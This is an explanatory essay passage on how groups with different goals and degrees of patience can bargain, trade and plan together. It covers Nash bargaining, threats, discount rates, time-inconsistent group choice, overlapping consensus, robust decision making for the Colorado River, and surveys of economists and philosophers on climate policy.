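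The argument is much weaker for linear goals. A party with a linear goal should try to take 90 per cent of the thousandfold total if its chance of success is above 500/900, or about 56 per cent, even if failure would destroy everything it has. A party with a logarithmic goal would never take that risk.

The timing of growth also matters. Seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent also multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but if the parties look only one step ahead, the threshold is 41 per cent every time, so they have seventeen chances to fight over a small gain. In a later article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler accepts that the argument depends on people facing one decision about the whole expansion. He also lists things that growth doesn't make plentiful, such as status and power over others. If two parties each want to be richer than the other, their goals are still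 directly opposed even with a thousand times the money.

### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider dividing all the galaxies within reach between a majority who would be almost fully satisfied by a happy, free civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority who are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the rest. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, even though the minority would get billions of times more space.

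This works because the majority's goal is satiable. If both groups had linear goals, the majority would want the other galaxies too, and an equal division would give each side only half the value it would get from having everything. Both could still gain from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which serve two goals with the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others value only wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. The land around the Kennedy Space Center in Florida is a modest example, since it is also a wildlife refuge. If a refuge with a launch site gave conservationists and expansionists each 90 per cent of what they wanted from a piece of land, both would do far better by sharing all of it than by dividing it in half.

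Such goods may be rare among linear goals. The best way to produce bliss is probably very specific, as is the best way to produce wisdom, so a compromise may do badly at both. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with similar views can have less to trade than people with different ones. If Annie and Bob both want temples, but to different gods, no temple will satisfy both. Claudia, who cares about the environment, may be able to make a better deal with either of them.

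Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates how much hybrid goods could achieve. With two linear parties of equal size, even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each gets. With a hundred parties, each could get a hundred times as much, but only if the hybrid were nearly ideal by every party's standard.

According to the essay, the prospects are better for goods that everyone values a little. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations. If they all switch to civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something a thousandth as good, which makes them a thousand times better off. But each person would do slightly better still by keeping their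 own simulations while the other 999,999 switch. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but the essay reports that it is surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would do the same.

### Do people become more generous as they get richer?

The scope for these deals depends on what people want once they are very rich. The hope that wealth will make them generous rests on the assumption that they soon run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is the money she spends on herself and y is the money she gives away. She keeps the first £1 million and gives away the rest, because below £1 million another pound spent on herself adds more to her utility than a pound given away. She would therefore give nothing if she had £500,000 and 99.9 per cent of her money if she had £1 billion.

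Today's billionaires don't behave that way. They give away an estimated 6 per cent or so of the return on their wealth, though this figure is rough because it assumes that they give the same proportion of their wealth as other very rich people. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of the money they part with. Whether this makes them more generous than the 6 per cent figure suggests depends on what eventually happens to the money they reinvest. Within rich countries, Moorhouse and MacAskill find little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give, and the correlation may be negative.

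The later Forethought essay notes that one can describe present behaviour by assuming that people spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good. If so, people who became a thousand times richer would give a thousand times as much, but still the same share of their money. This wouldn't support the claim that most resources in a rich future will go to altruistic ends.

Growing wealth may therefore make bargaining harder eventually. At first it satisfies the goals that take few resources to satisfy, which is why Drexler expects less conflict. People then turn to their remaining goals, which are more likely to be linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a bargain made now might use few resources to give many people most of what they want, whereas they would ask for far more once they were rich. They also point out that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection.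 People may accept a fair procedure now that they would reject once they knew it would go against them. But an early bargain binds people who had no part in it, and it relies on today's knowledge.

### Threats

The conservationists could improve their position without offering anyone anything, by credibly threatening to block the households' rebate in court if the talks fail. The disagreement point would return to zero for everyone, and Nash's division would return to 16, 46 and 38 per cent. This would raise the conservationists' utility from 4.7 to 6.2 without a lawsuit. Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargaining with threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. If threats improve a group's outcome, every group has a reason to put resources into ways of hurting the others.

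Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could undo much of the benefit of moral trade. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. Trade never leaves him in that position, because he can turn down a bad offer and be no worse off.

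If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could be enormous. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into making the worst possible things and the other 99 per cent into the best. If good and bad count equally, the future keeps 98 per cent of its possible value. If the bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to people who make them.

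A charter could exclude threats when it sets the disagreement point. To identify them, the trustees could ask whether a party would still do something if it had no effect on the negotiations. The council would presumably give the households their rebate whatever the other groups did, whereas Alice would have no reason to hurt animals if Bob couldn't pay her. But motives are easy to disguise, and the conservationists could say they had always objected to the rebate on principle. Legal systems forbid some kinds of extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would be easy to define and ban every harmful threat in a way that all sides would accept.

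### Those with no seat at the table

Nash's rule multiplies the bargaining parties' gains and picks the deal with the largest product. The product leaves out the gains and losses of anyone who isn't bargaining, such as hens, people living in 2126 or residents of the next city, so the rule can pick a deal that ruins them.

The trustees could give the hens a delegate. If the delegate wants money only for better farms, and the three groups care nothing about farms, Nash's rule gives the hens exactly a quarter of the fund, however many hens there are. Every extra seat has a large effect like this, which gives groups a reason to split. If the conservationists registered as two groups with identical scores, wild nature would get two thirds of the fund, expansion one third and consumption nothing. The trustees can prevent this by giving each group's gain an exponent in proportion to its membership,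 so that splitting makes no difference. But then they have to decide how many residents a hen is worth, which is the question that a utilitarian would have asked at the start. (The moral parliament avoids counting hens by giving seats to theories instead.)

Those with no say in a bargain can still benefit if some of the people making it care about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if digital minds ever exist, a minority who care about them could bargain for their better treatment, as long as the majority had to give up little. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, argues that even nobles who care very little about peasants may all be better off under a tax that helps the peasants. Suppose each of 1,000 nobles values a pound for the peasants as much as a penny for himself. None will give anything on his own. But if each pays a tax of £1, the peasants get £1,000, which is worth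 £10 to each noble. With only 50 nobles, the same tax would be worth 50p to each, and they would all vote against it. How well the peasants do therefore depends on how many nobles share power.

This protection depends on what the minority can offer in exchange. If meat became much more profitable, they might no longer be able to offer enough, although the hens would suffer as much as before. A theory that counts the hens' suffering directly avoids this problem, but it protects them only if someone with power acts on it.

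People not yet born may do better if the groups' talks fail than under any deal the three groups would sign, because if the fund then stays invested, the residents of 2126 will inherit all of it. A delegate with a veto could use this to demand a lot on their behalf. But today's groups would first have to grant that veto, which would mean giving up part of their own shares to people who can offer them nothing in return.

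## Combining different degrees of patience

Residents who want the same thing from the fund can still disagree about when they want it. One might want a park next year, while another might prefer to let the money grow and leave her grandchildren a much bigger park.

### What a discount rate does

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit that arrives in a year. Someone with a factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 99 units now and 100 next year. Her discount rate is about 1 per cent, because 1/0.99 is about 1.01. Each further year of waiting multiplies the value by the factor again, so small differences in the rate become enormous over a century:

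| Yearly discount rate | Value today of £1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | £1,000 |
| 1% | £370 |
| 2% | £138 |
| 5% | £7.60 |

At 5 per cent, the trustees shouldn't spend even £8 today to give the residents of 2126 a benefit of £1,000.

There are two very different reasons to discount later money. One is pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. The other is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

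r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money, δ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

Suppose δ is 0, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The rule then gives a rate of 2 per cent, although the planner cares about people in 2126 as much as about people today. She discounts their money only because they will be about seven times as rich, so her rate would fall to zero if growth stopped.

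### Whose impatience?

δ can mean either how much less a person's well-being ought to count because she lives later (the ethical reading) or how much less people actually care about later benefits (the descriptive reading). Economists can try to infer the descriptive value from saving and interest rates.

*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) recounts the best-known dispute between the two readings, which concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern argued in 2007 that the only good reason to discount later people's well-being is that they might never exist, and he set δ at 0.1 per cent. William Nordhaus derived a δ of 1.5 per cent from an average market return of 5.5 per cent. The well-being of people a century from now counts about 90 per cent as much as ours at Stern's rate and 23 per cent as much at Nordhaus's. One estimate put the harm from an extra tonne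 of emissions in 2020 at about $300 with Stern's discounting and $35 with Nordhaus's.

Goal-based planning seems to require the descriptive reading, but the trustees have to be careful about which behaviour they describe. Ben's habit of spending his January bonus is evidence, at most, of how he feels about his own old age, not of how much he thinks the people of 2126 matter. Pakhnin also cites a survey of about 7,000 students in 53 countries, in which the median country's yearly discount rate was 100 per cent. At that rate, £1,000 in ten years is worth about £1 today, and hardly any long-term plan would be worth making.

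People may also be more patient when they choose together. In one experiment that Pakhnin describes, 42 per cent of individual decisions were patient, compared with 81 per cent when groups of five voted. So the trustees should ask residents how they would weigh one generation against another, instead of inferring it from their savings.

### A group that reverses its plans

Suppose the trustees ask two residents and get different answers. Olwen's yearly discount factor is 0.99 and Rhys's is 0.90. The fund will make a payout that benefits them equally, measured in points of well-being. The trustees add their valuations of the payout with equal weights, the kind of sum that Harsanyi's conditions require.

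For a benefit next year, the group's discount factor is the average of 0.99 and 0.90, or 0.945, so its discount rate is about 5.8 per cent. For a benefit in year 50, Olwen's factor is 0.605 and Rhys's is only 0.005, so Olwen's preferences almost entirely determine how the group compares year 50 with year 51.

| Year | Olwen's share of the group's valuation | Group's rate for waiting one more year |
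|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 72% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 99% | 1.1% |

If the group can have 100 points today or 105 next year, it takes the 100, because the later payout is worth only 105 × 0.945, or 99.2, today. If the choice is between 100 in year 50 and 105 in year 51, the payouts are worth 30.5 and 31.7 today, so the group plans to wait. But if the trustees apply equal weights afresh when year 50 arrives, they face the first choice again and take the 100. The group reverses its plan even though Olwen's and Rhys's patience hasn't changed.

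This can lose the group much of the fund's value. Suppose the fund would provide 100 points today, grows by 5 per cent a year, and must pay out all at once within fifty years. A payout in year 50 would be 1,147 points, which the group values at 350 today, so it would prefer to wait. But in year 49, a group that applies equal weights afresh will spend the money rather than wait another year. Knowing this, it will spend the money in year 48, and so on back to the beginning, so it takes the 100 points today.

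### No compromise factor

Perhaps the trustees should just pick one factor between Olwen's and Rhys's and use it for every year. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, which appeared in its final form in 2015, show what goes wrong, with an example much like this one:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 11 | 4 | 16 |

Someone who cares only about the first year prefers B, by 11 to 10. Someone who counts every year equally also prefers B, by 31 to 30. But a planner who compromises on a discount factor of 0.5 scores A at 17.5 and B at 17, so she chooses A even though both people prefer B.

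Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. They considered people who differ in patience, are each consistent, and all share the same stream of benefits. A group's utility function is time-consistent if it ranks two plans the same way however far off both are, and uses the same ranking every year. If the function is time-consistent and always agrees with a unanimous preference, it must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone who is more or less patient.

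The two people who prefer plan B do so because of its results in different years, but neither is mistaken about the facts. A planner therefore needs a better reason to overrule them than the claim that their agreement is spurious, like the two duellists' agreement to fight.

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for a group whose members differ in patience. Sixty people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices about payments to groups of three others. The researchers created different degrees of patience by giving group members different exchange rates for tokens that stood for successive periods. For instance, one member had a factor of 0.2 and another had 0.9. These were their payoffs in cents (the third member got 80 in every case):

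| | Impatient member | Patient member | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in the first period | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 tokens in the second period | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 tokens in the second period | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 tokens in the third period | 6 | 130 | 136 |

Someone who maximises the total takes the earlier payment in the first pair and the later one in the second, as Olwen and Rhys's group does. On questions like these, 75 per cent of the sixty participants were biased towards the present in this way, and only one was consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also tried to avoid unequal payoffs.

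Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that all of these were one-off choices. No participant picked a plan and then got a chance to abandon it after the first period's payment. The results are good evidence that people choosing for a mixed group treat near and distant delays differently, but they don't show that those people would abandon a plan.

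### Keeping the original weights

Millner and Heal also have a reply to the theorem. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines sticking to a plan with applying the same rule afresh every year. A group whose members differ in patience can stick to its plan if it gives up the fresh start. To do so, it has to give person i this weight in year t:

wᵢβᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼβⱼᵗ

Here wᵢ is the person's original weight and βᵢ is her discount factor. For Olwen, this formula gives the middle column of the earlier table. By year 50 she has 99 per cent of the weight, and the group waits for the 105 points as planned. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the very long-run result of this kind of averaging a "dictatorship of the patient".

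Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a cousin's fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ada spends hers over the next decade, while Bertha saves. A planner who divides the remaining money equally when they are seventy will give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, who will spend those too. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Similarly, if Rhys got his way in the early years, he has little reason to complain when Olwen gets hers in year 50.

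But Rhys will probably be dead by then. Suppose his granddaughter Carys is as impatient as he was. She got nothing from the early spending, and it would be strange to tell her that her opinion counts for less than 1 per cent because her grandfather didn't care about the 2070s. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that finds oil, where each generation must decide how much to extract. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier and later generations have no voice, but they don't claim that it should.

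Carys may still have a good reason to wait. If she and her contemporaries take the 100 points, the residents of the following year lose 105, and some of them may be too young to vote or not yet born. But this reason comes from those residents' interests, and it would be just as strong if the founders had never chosen weights. The formula shows what the founders must do to be consistent with themselves, but it doesn't give people who never agreed to the plan a reason to defer to it.

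### Trading over time

If the benefits are private, Olwen and Rhys don't need a common discount rate. Suppose the fund gives each of them 50 a year, both value money logarithmically, and they can lend to each other. Rhys will borrow heavily, so in the first year he spends 91 of their combined 100 and Olwen spends 9. They spend about equal amounts in year 24, and by year 50 Rhys is down to 8. At the start, both prefer this plan to spending 50 a year for ever.

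Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital. Later economists proved a harsher result, which Pakhnin summarises. In the standard model with private consumption, any Pareto-optimal division eventually leaves everyone except the most patient with almost nothing, even if the differences in patience are tiny. If people can't borrow, the most patient still own all the capital, but the others at least keep their wages. Whether Rhys at eighty should have to repay a loan he agreed to at thirty is a question of how to weigh one person's successive selves, but it would be much worse if Carys had to repay it for him.

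Olwen and Rhys can't make such a deal over a wild moor, because they both get the same moor in the same year. Pakhnin contrasts a meadow, which villagers can divide into plots, with a fishing ground, where the fish swim from one plot to the next. The villagers have to agree on a total catch, which means agreeing on how patient to be.

Voting on complete plans for many years doesn't settle it. The plan that the voter with median patience likes best can lose to one with more at the beginning and end and less in between, because patient and impatient voters both support that one. Majority votes can then go in a circle, as they did over the three uses of the fund.

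Voting each year on what share of the fund to spend works better. If Olwen, Rhys and a third resident with a factor of 0.95 all value spending logarithmically, they want to spend 1, 10 and 5 per cent a year respectively. The median, 5 per cent, wins every year, so the group never reverses its plan. This doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because the group is following the median voter. But although the plan is consistent, its factor of 0.95 gives the well-being of residents a century from now, in 2126, less than 1 per cent of the weight of ours.

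### What experts recommend

Governments often take advice from economists on discount rates. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) contacted 627 academics who had published on the subject. They received 262 responses and based their main results on the 185 people who gave numbers in the original survey. They asked about public projects with effects on later generations, after adjusting the benefits for risk. The recommended rates for money ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, but the median was 2 per cent, which 77 per cent of the experts found acceptable. Fewer accepted Stern's overall rate of 1.4 per cent (58 per cent) or the 4.5 per cent that Nordhaus had used for the long term (31 per cent).

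The experts agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean was 1.1 per cent and the highest was 8 per cent. At a rate of zero, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts as much as ours. At the median rate it counts 61 per cent as much, and at the mean rate only a third as much. Only 36 experts recommended the discount rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers, and most recommended a lower one. One reason they gave was uncertainty about growth.

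For Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, the researchers asked philosophers the same questions:

| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for money (r) | 2% | 2.4% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight that ethical considerations should have | 70% | 80% |

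The philosophers came closer to treating all generations equally, which lowers the discount rate, but their median η was higher, which raises it if later people are richer. The agreement between philosophers and economists therefore depends on growth. If growth stopped, only pure time preference would be left in the Ramsey rule, and people a century from now would count 93 per cent as much as people today at the philosophers' median, compared with 61 per cent at the economists'. The philosophers' figures are also much less reliable, since only 15 of them gave any numbers. Many were reluctant to reduce the question to a few parameters.

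In the latest update, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026), Freeman and Groom, who were members of both research teams, advised the British Treasury on how public bodies should discount. They kept pure time preference at 0.5 per cent and recommended a rate of 2 per cent before any adjustment for risk, after comparing the Ramsey rule with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a new survey. Adding 1 per cent for the risk of an ordinary project would make the rate 3 per cent for the first 30 years, 2.5 per cent up to year 75 and 2.25 per cent up to year 125. According to HM Treasury, the schedule under review starts at 3.5 per cent and falls to 3 and then 2.5 per cent. The recommendations, which are not Treasury policy, would raise the present value of £1,000 in a hundred years from about £51 to £78.

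The discount rates in both schedules fall over time, like the group's rate for Olwen and Rhys, so a department that restarts the schedule for each decision can reverse its plans as they did. Under the proposed schedule, the department discounts the wait from year 50 to year 51 at 2.5 per cent if it decides today, but at 3 per cent if it decides in year 50.

### Averages or a zero rate

Ramsey thought that discounting later people's well-being was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. A toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, and it is hard to see how the date could make it matter less. On this view, averaging residents' impatience is like averaging their opinions on whether people in the next city feel pain, because a survey of how much residents care about later generations can't establish how much those generations matter.

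A philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues replied that people may give more weight to those near and dear to them. This is plausible for Hanna and her grandchildren, but weaker for trustees who hold money for the whole city, including people nobody has met yet.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans worried that a zero rate could require too much saving. If the fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the city's goal is linear, each generation can do more good by reinvesting the money than by spending it, so no one ever spends it. Pakhnin reports that Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A fixed payout date, like Franklin's, or a high enough η would prevent this, the latter because the benefits of waiting shrink as later people get richer. Neither remedy requires giving less weight to anyone's well-being because of when they live.

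Goal-based planners don't have to accept today's average either, because later residents have goals too. Pakhnin describes a result by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, who weaken the unanimity condition so that a planner must follow a preference only if every person in every generation shares it. Plan B then no longer has unanimous support, because an impatient resident of year 2 would get 4 instead of 10. If people differ only in patience, a planner can now use any constant discount factor above that of the least patient person, and still be consistent and give some weight to everyone in every generation. For Olwen and Rhys, that means any factor above 0.90. With a factor of 0.91, the people of 2126 would count for less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of what we do, and with 0.999 they would count for about 90 per cent. The trustees would still have to choose between those factors, and they couldn't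 find out which is right by asking today's residents how impatient they are.

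## Plans that people with different goals can support

Olwen and Rhys may never agree on a discount factor, but both would vote to repair a leaking reservoir. Rhys wants water this summer, and Olwen knows the leak will cost far more to fix in 2060. If enough decisions in a hundred-year plan are like this one, the trustees can leave many disputes about goals unsettled. They can look for plans and institutions that each group accepts for its own reasons, without first combining everyone's goals.

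### Different reasons for the same rules

The philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could remain stable when its members hold different religious and moral views. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he proposed an overlapping consensus, in which everyone accepts the same basic principles of justice for reasons from their own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian might support it because persecution causes misery.

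Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. The trustees could ask each group whether it would still support the charter if it had 80 per cent of the votes. If the households would then spend the whole fund on consumption, the charter is only a truce and may not last a hundred years.

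Rawls also needed a way to compare how well off people are without judging their aims. He used primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, which people want whatever their other aims are. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods aren't equally useful for every way of life. Money is more useful to someone who wants to travel than to someone who wants to live in a community that has given up private wealth.

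The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked for agreement on particular decisions rather than on principles. Three people may all want to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein called these incompletely theorised agreements. They let people cooperate without giving up their deepest beliefs, but they provide little guidance for the next decision. Suppose households vote to buy a marsh for flood protection and conservationists vote to buy it for its birds. If an engineer later proposes a pumping station on the nesting ground, the earlier vote won't settle whether the trustees should approve it.

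### The vector field method

People who disagree about how much a goal matters may still agree on how a change in circumstances should affect its importance. The "vector field" method of Bostrom and colleagues is based on this idea. If someone now gives a goal emphasis X, new circumstances Y should lead them to give it emphasis f_Y(X). For example, f_Y might add the same amount to everyone's X.

One of their recommendations is "epsilon-magnanimity", the idea that a very rich society should spend at least a tiny share of its resources on a wide range of goals that it can satisfy cheaply. In 2017, 5 per cent of the world's output would have given everyone about $530 a year. If output were 75 times larger, the same share would give everyone $40,000. This would make the argument for a guaranteed income much stronger, however much weight someone gives to equality.

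They also describe a planner who cares a little about farm animals but mostly about people who like meat. For example, suppose banning factory farming costs each resident £200 a year, and welfare grows with the natural logarithm of income. A council member votes for the ban if the weight X she gives the animals is greater than the welfare each resident loses. That loss is about 0.01 at an income of £20,000, but only 0.0002 at £1 million.

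| Weight on animals (X) | Vote when incomes are £20,000 | Vote when incomes are £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ban | Ban |
| 0.001 | Allow | Ban |
| 0 | Allow | Allow |

As incomes rise, no one becomes more favourable to factory farming, and almost everyone who cares about the animals at all ends up supporting a ban. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that for a very rich society, avoiding zero generosity matters more than raising average generosity. Suppose ending poverty abroad costs £100 billion a year. Under one charter, a country is equally likely to give away 10 per cent of its national income or nothing. Under another, it always gives 0.1 per cent. If its income is £1 trillion, the first charter has an even chance of ending poverty, while the second provides only a hundredth of the money needed. If its income is £100 trillion, the second charter certainly ends poverty, while the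 first still has only an even chance.

This approach works only for goals that limited resources can satisfy and that other people oppose mainly because of the resources they would use. It wouldn't satisfy an expansionist who values each additional unit of resources as much as the last. It also wouldn't support residents who want to keep a despised minority out of a park. Excluding the minority may take few resources, but the minority objects to the exclusion itself.

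The method fails when f is just a lookup table. Suppose space travel becomes ten times cheaper. The expansionists may want to spend more of the fund on it because each pound buys more, the conservationists may want to spend less because private companies will go anyway, and the households may want to tax launches. The trustees can list these reactions, but they can't draw a general lesson from them, so they still have to choose between the groups. Some general patterns are useless too. If new circumstances give two groups stronger reasons to attack each other, the advice "attack more" fits each group, but neither would want both to follow it. Bostrom and colleagues exclude such advice.

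Even a useful pattern in how people respond to new information may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose three residents want to keep 2, 6 and 10 per cent of the fund in an emergency reserve, and after a new flood forecast each raises their figure by half, to 3, 9 and 15 per cent. If the reserve is currently 6 per cent, the first resident still wants to cut it and the other two want to increase it.

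### A waystation for a whole society

Forethought applies Rawls's idea of primary goods to whole societies in its essay on viatopia, the waystation from which a society could reach a near-best future. It proposes "societal primary goods" that would help a society whatever future its members want:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to coordinate to avoid war
- the ability to benefit from trade
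- very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia would also need ways to choose well among possible futures. People would need the ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and public debate would have to favour better arguments. The essay compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, or lost travellers climbing a hill to see where they are.

A utopian planner starts with an ideal society and works towards it. Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook "protopianism". Forethought objects that this approach doesn't help people set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't help them decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and coordination. People who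 take this approach may choose quick benefits that harm the long-term future.

But people who favour piecemeal reform also want wealth, knowledge and safety, so the two approaches will often recommend the same policies. They differ more over problems that don't affect anyone yet. A trustee who favours piecemeal reform might spend the whole budget on leaking roofs, while one who wants a viatopia might set some aside for a seed bank or a standing citizens' panel.

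MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. Forethought now treats this as one possible viatopia. Any version has to balance two of the essay's conditions, keeping many futures possible and making the institutions that do so hard to overturn. If the rules of debate turn out to favour one side, those institutions would lock in that advantage.

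#### Could markets do the job?

One reader of the essay suggested that competitive markets might be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligent AI, and tax activities that harm third parties. The future would emerge from what people bought and sold, so nobody would have to choose a destination.

The suggestion draws on two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no possible Pareto improvement. But there may also be no Pareto improvement when one person owns nearly everything and billions are miserable, because helping the others would mean taking something from the owner. The second is that, under further conditions, a market can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way, but someone still has to decide which redistribution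 is right. The reader who made the suggestion agreed that it has to include redistribution.

Markets also work badly for shared goods. Suppose a developer offers £2 million for the moor, and each of 10,000 residents would pay £300 to keep it wild. Keeping it wild is worth £3 million to them in total, but if each waits for the others to pay, the developer gets it. People who will want the moor in 2126 can't bid.

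### Plans that survive many futures

Trustees who have to build a flood defence can't leave the choice to a market, but they may be able to find a design that people who disagree about the future can accept. Planners who use robust decision making, the method behind Lempert and colleagues' study of the next hundred years, test plans in many possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. The Bureau of Reclamation, the American agency that manages the big dams on the Colorado River, defines robustness as performing acceptably well across a broad range of conditions.

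Here is a small example with three flood defences, scored from 0 to 10:

| | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| High wall now | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Low wall that can be raised later | 8 | 7 | 6 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. For example, among three options for flood protection, building no wall can fall up to 7 points short and a high wall up to 5, but a low wall never falls more than 2 short. Analysts look for the conditions in which even the low wall does badly and use them to improve the design. They can also score each plan separately on flood damage, effects on birds, and cost, so that every group can check the results it cares about. Somebody still has to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable.

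The bureau and seven American states used this method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between the four upstream states and the three downstream states (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep). The study combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would run the reservoirs, making 23,508 futures. Analysts tested whether enough water would reach the downstream states and whether Lake Mead would stay above 1,000 feet. They also looked at hydropower, recreation and wildlife. They found that the downstream supply was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

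Participants put together four packages of measures, such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. One package focused on a reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. A simulated manager checked the reservoirs and recent river flow every year, and added the next measure in a package only when conditions became bad enough. When supplies were declining, the reliability package and the combined one did best at preventing critically low water in Lake Mead, but they could cost up to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost about $5 billion and did less well. The fourth package, which most participants could accept, kept costs down but could do less to reduce the risk of shortages. Some futures were so dry that none of the packages was enough.

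The states could agree to start with some low-regret measures, but the river has continued to decline. The Bureau of Reclamation held more than 100 meetings on new rules without reaching consensus, according to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the downstream states offered to take less water, while the upstream states offered no new cuts, saying that reduced snowmelt had already cut their supply. The federal government imposed its own rules in August. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* explains that these rules cut the usual allocation by 27 per cent for Arizona, 17 per cent for Nevada and 10 per cent for California in 2027 and 2028. Nevada sued within days, and Arizona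 later asked to join the case.

The downstream states have since negotiated an alternative that would share the cuts differently. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reports that their leaders agreed on the concept months ago but have struggled to decide which farms and cities will take less water. The river's largest user, a California farm district with strong legal rights, is not part of the agreement. Everyone on the river has a reason to keep the reservoirs from running dry, and thousands of simulations can show how much water that requires, but not who should take less.

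### Philosophers and economists on climate policy

The survey of discount rates by Nesje and colleagues is better evidence that people can support the same policy for different reasons. The philosophers gave less weight than the economists to pure time preference and more to the falling value of money as people get richer, but these differences nearly cancel out. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2.58 per cent from the philosophers' median answers and 2.5 per cent from the economists'.

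The researchers then put each group's median answers into an updated version of DICE, a model of the economy and the climate used to find the best emissions policy. The estimated harm from an extra ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 using the philosophers' answers and $227 using the economists'. Both sets of answers led to policies that would keep warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

This agreement is between two medians, and no philosopher in the survey gave both median answers. Only ten philosophers gave both numbers that the model needed. When the model used each philosopher's own answers, the best policy kept warming below 2°C in just six of the ten cases. The surveys are also old, since the economists answered in 2014 and the philosophers in 2016 and 2017.

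The ranges of discount rates that people found acceptable are more encouraging. Ten of the 11 philosophers who gave a range, and most of the economists, accepted a rate of 2 per cent. Trustees who want broad support might therefore learn more by asking people which plans they would accept than by asking for their favourite. But the agreement would weaken if growth moved far from 1.7 per cent, the rate at which the two groups' median answers give the same discount rate.

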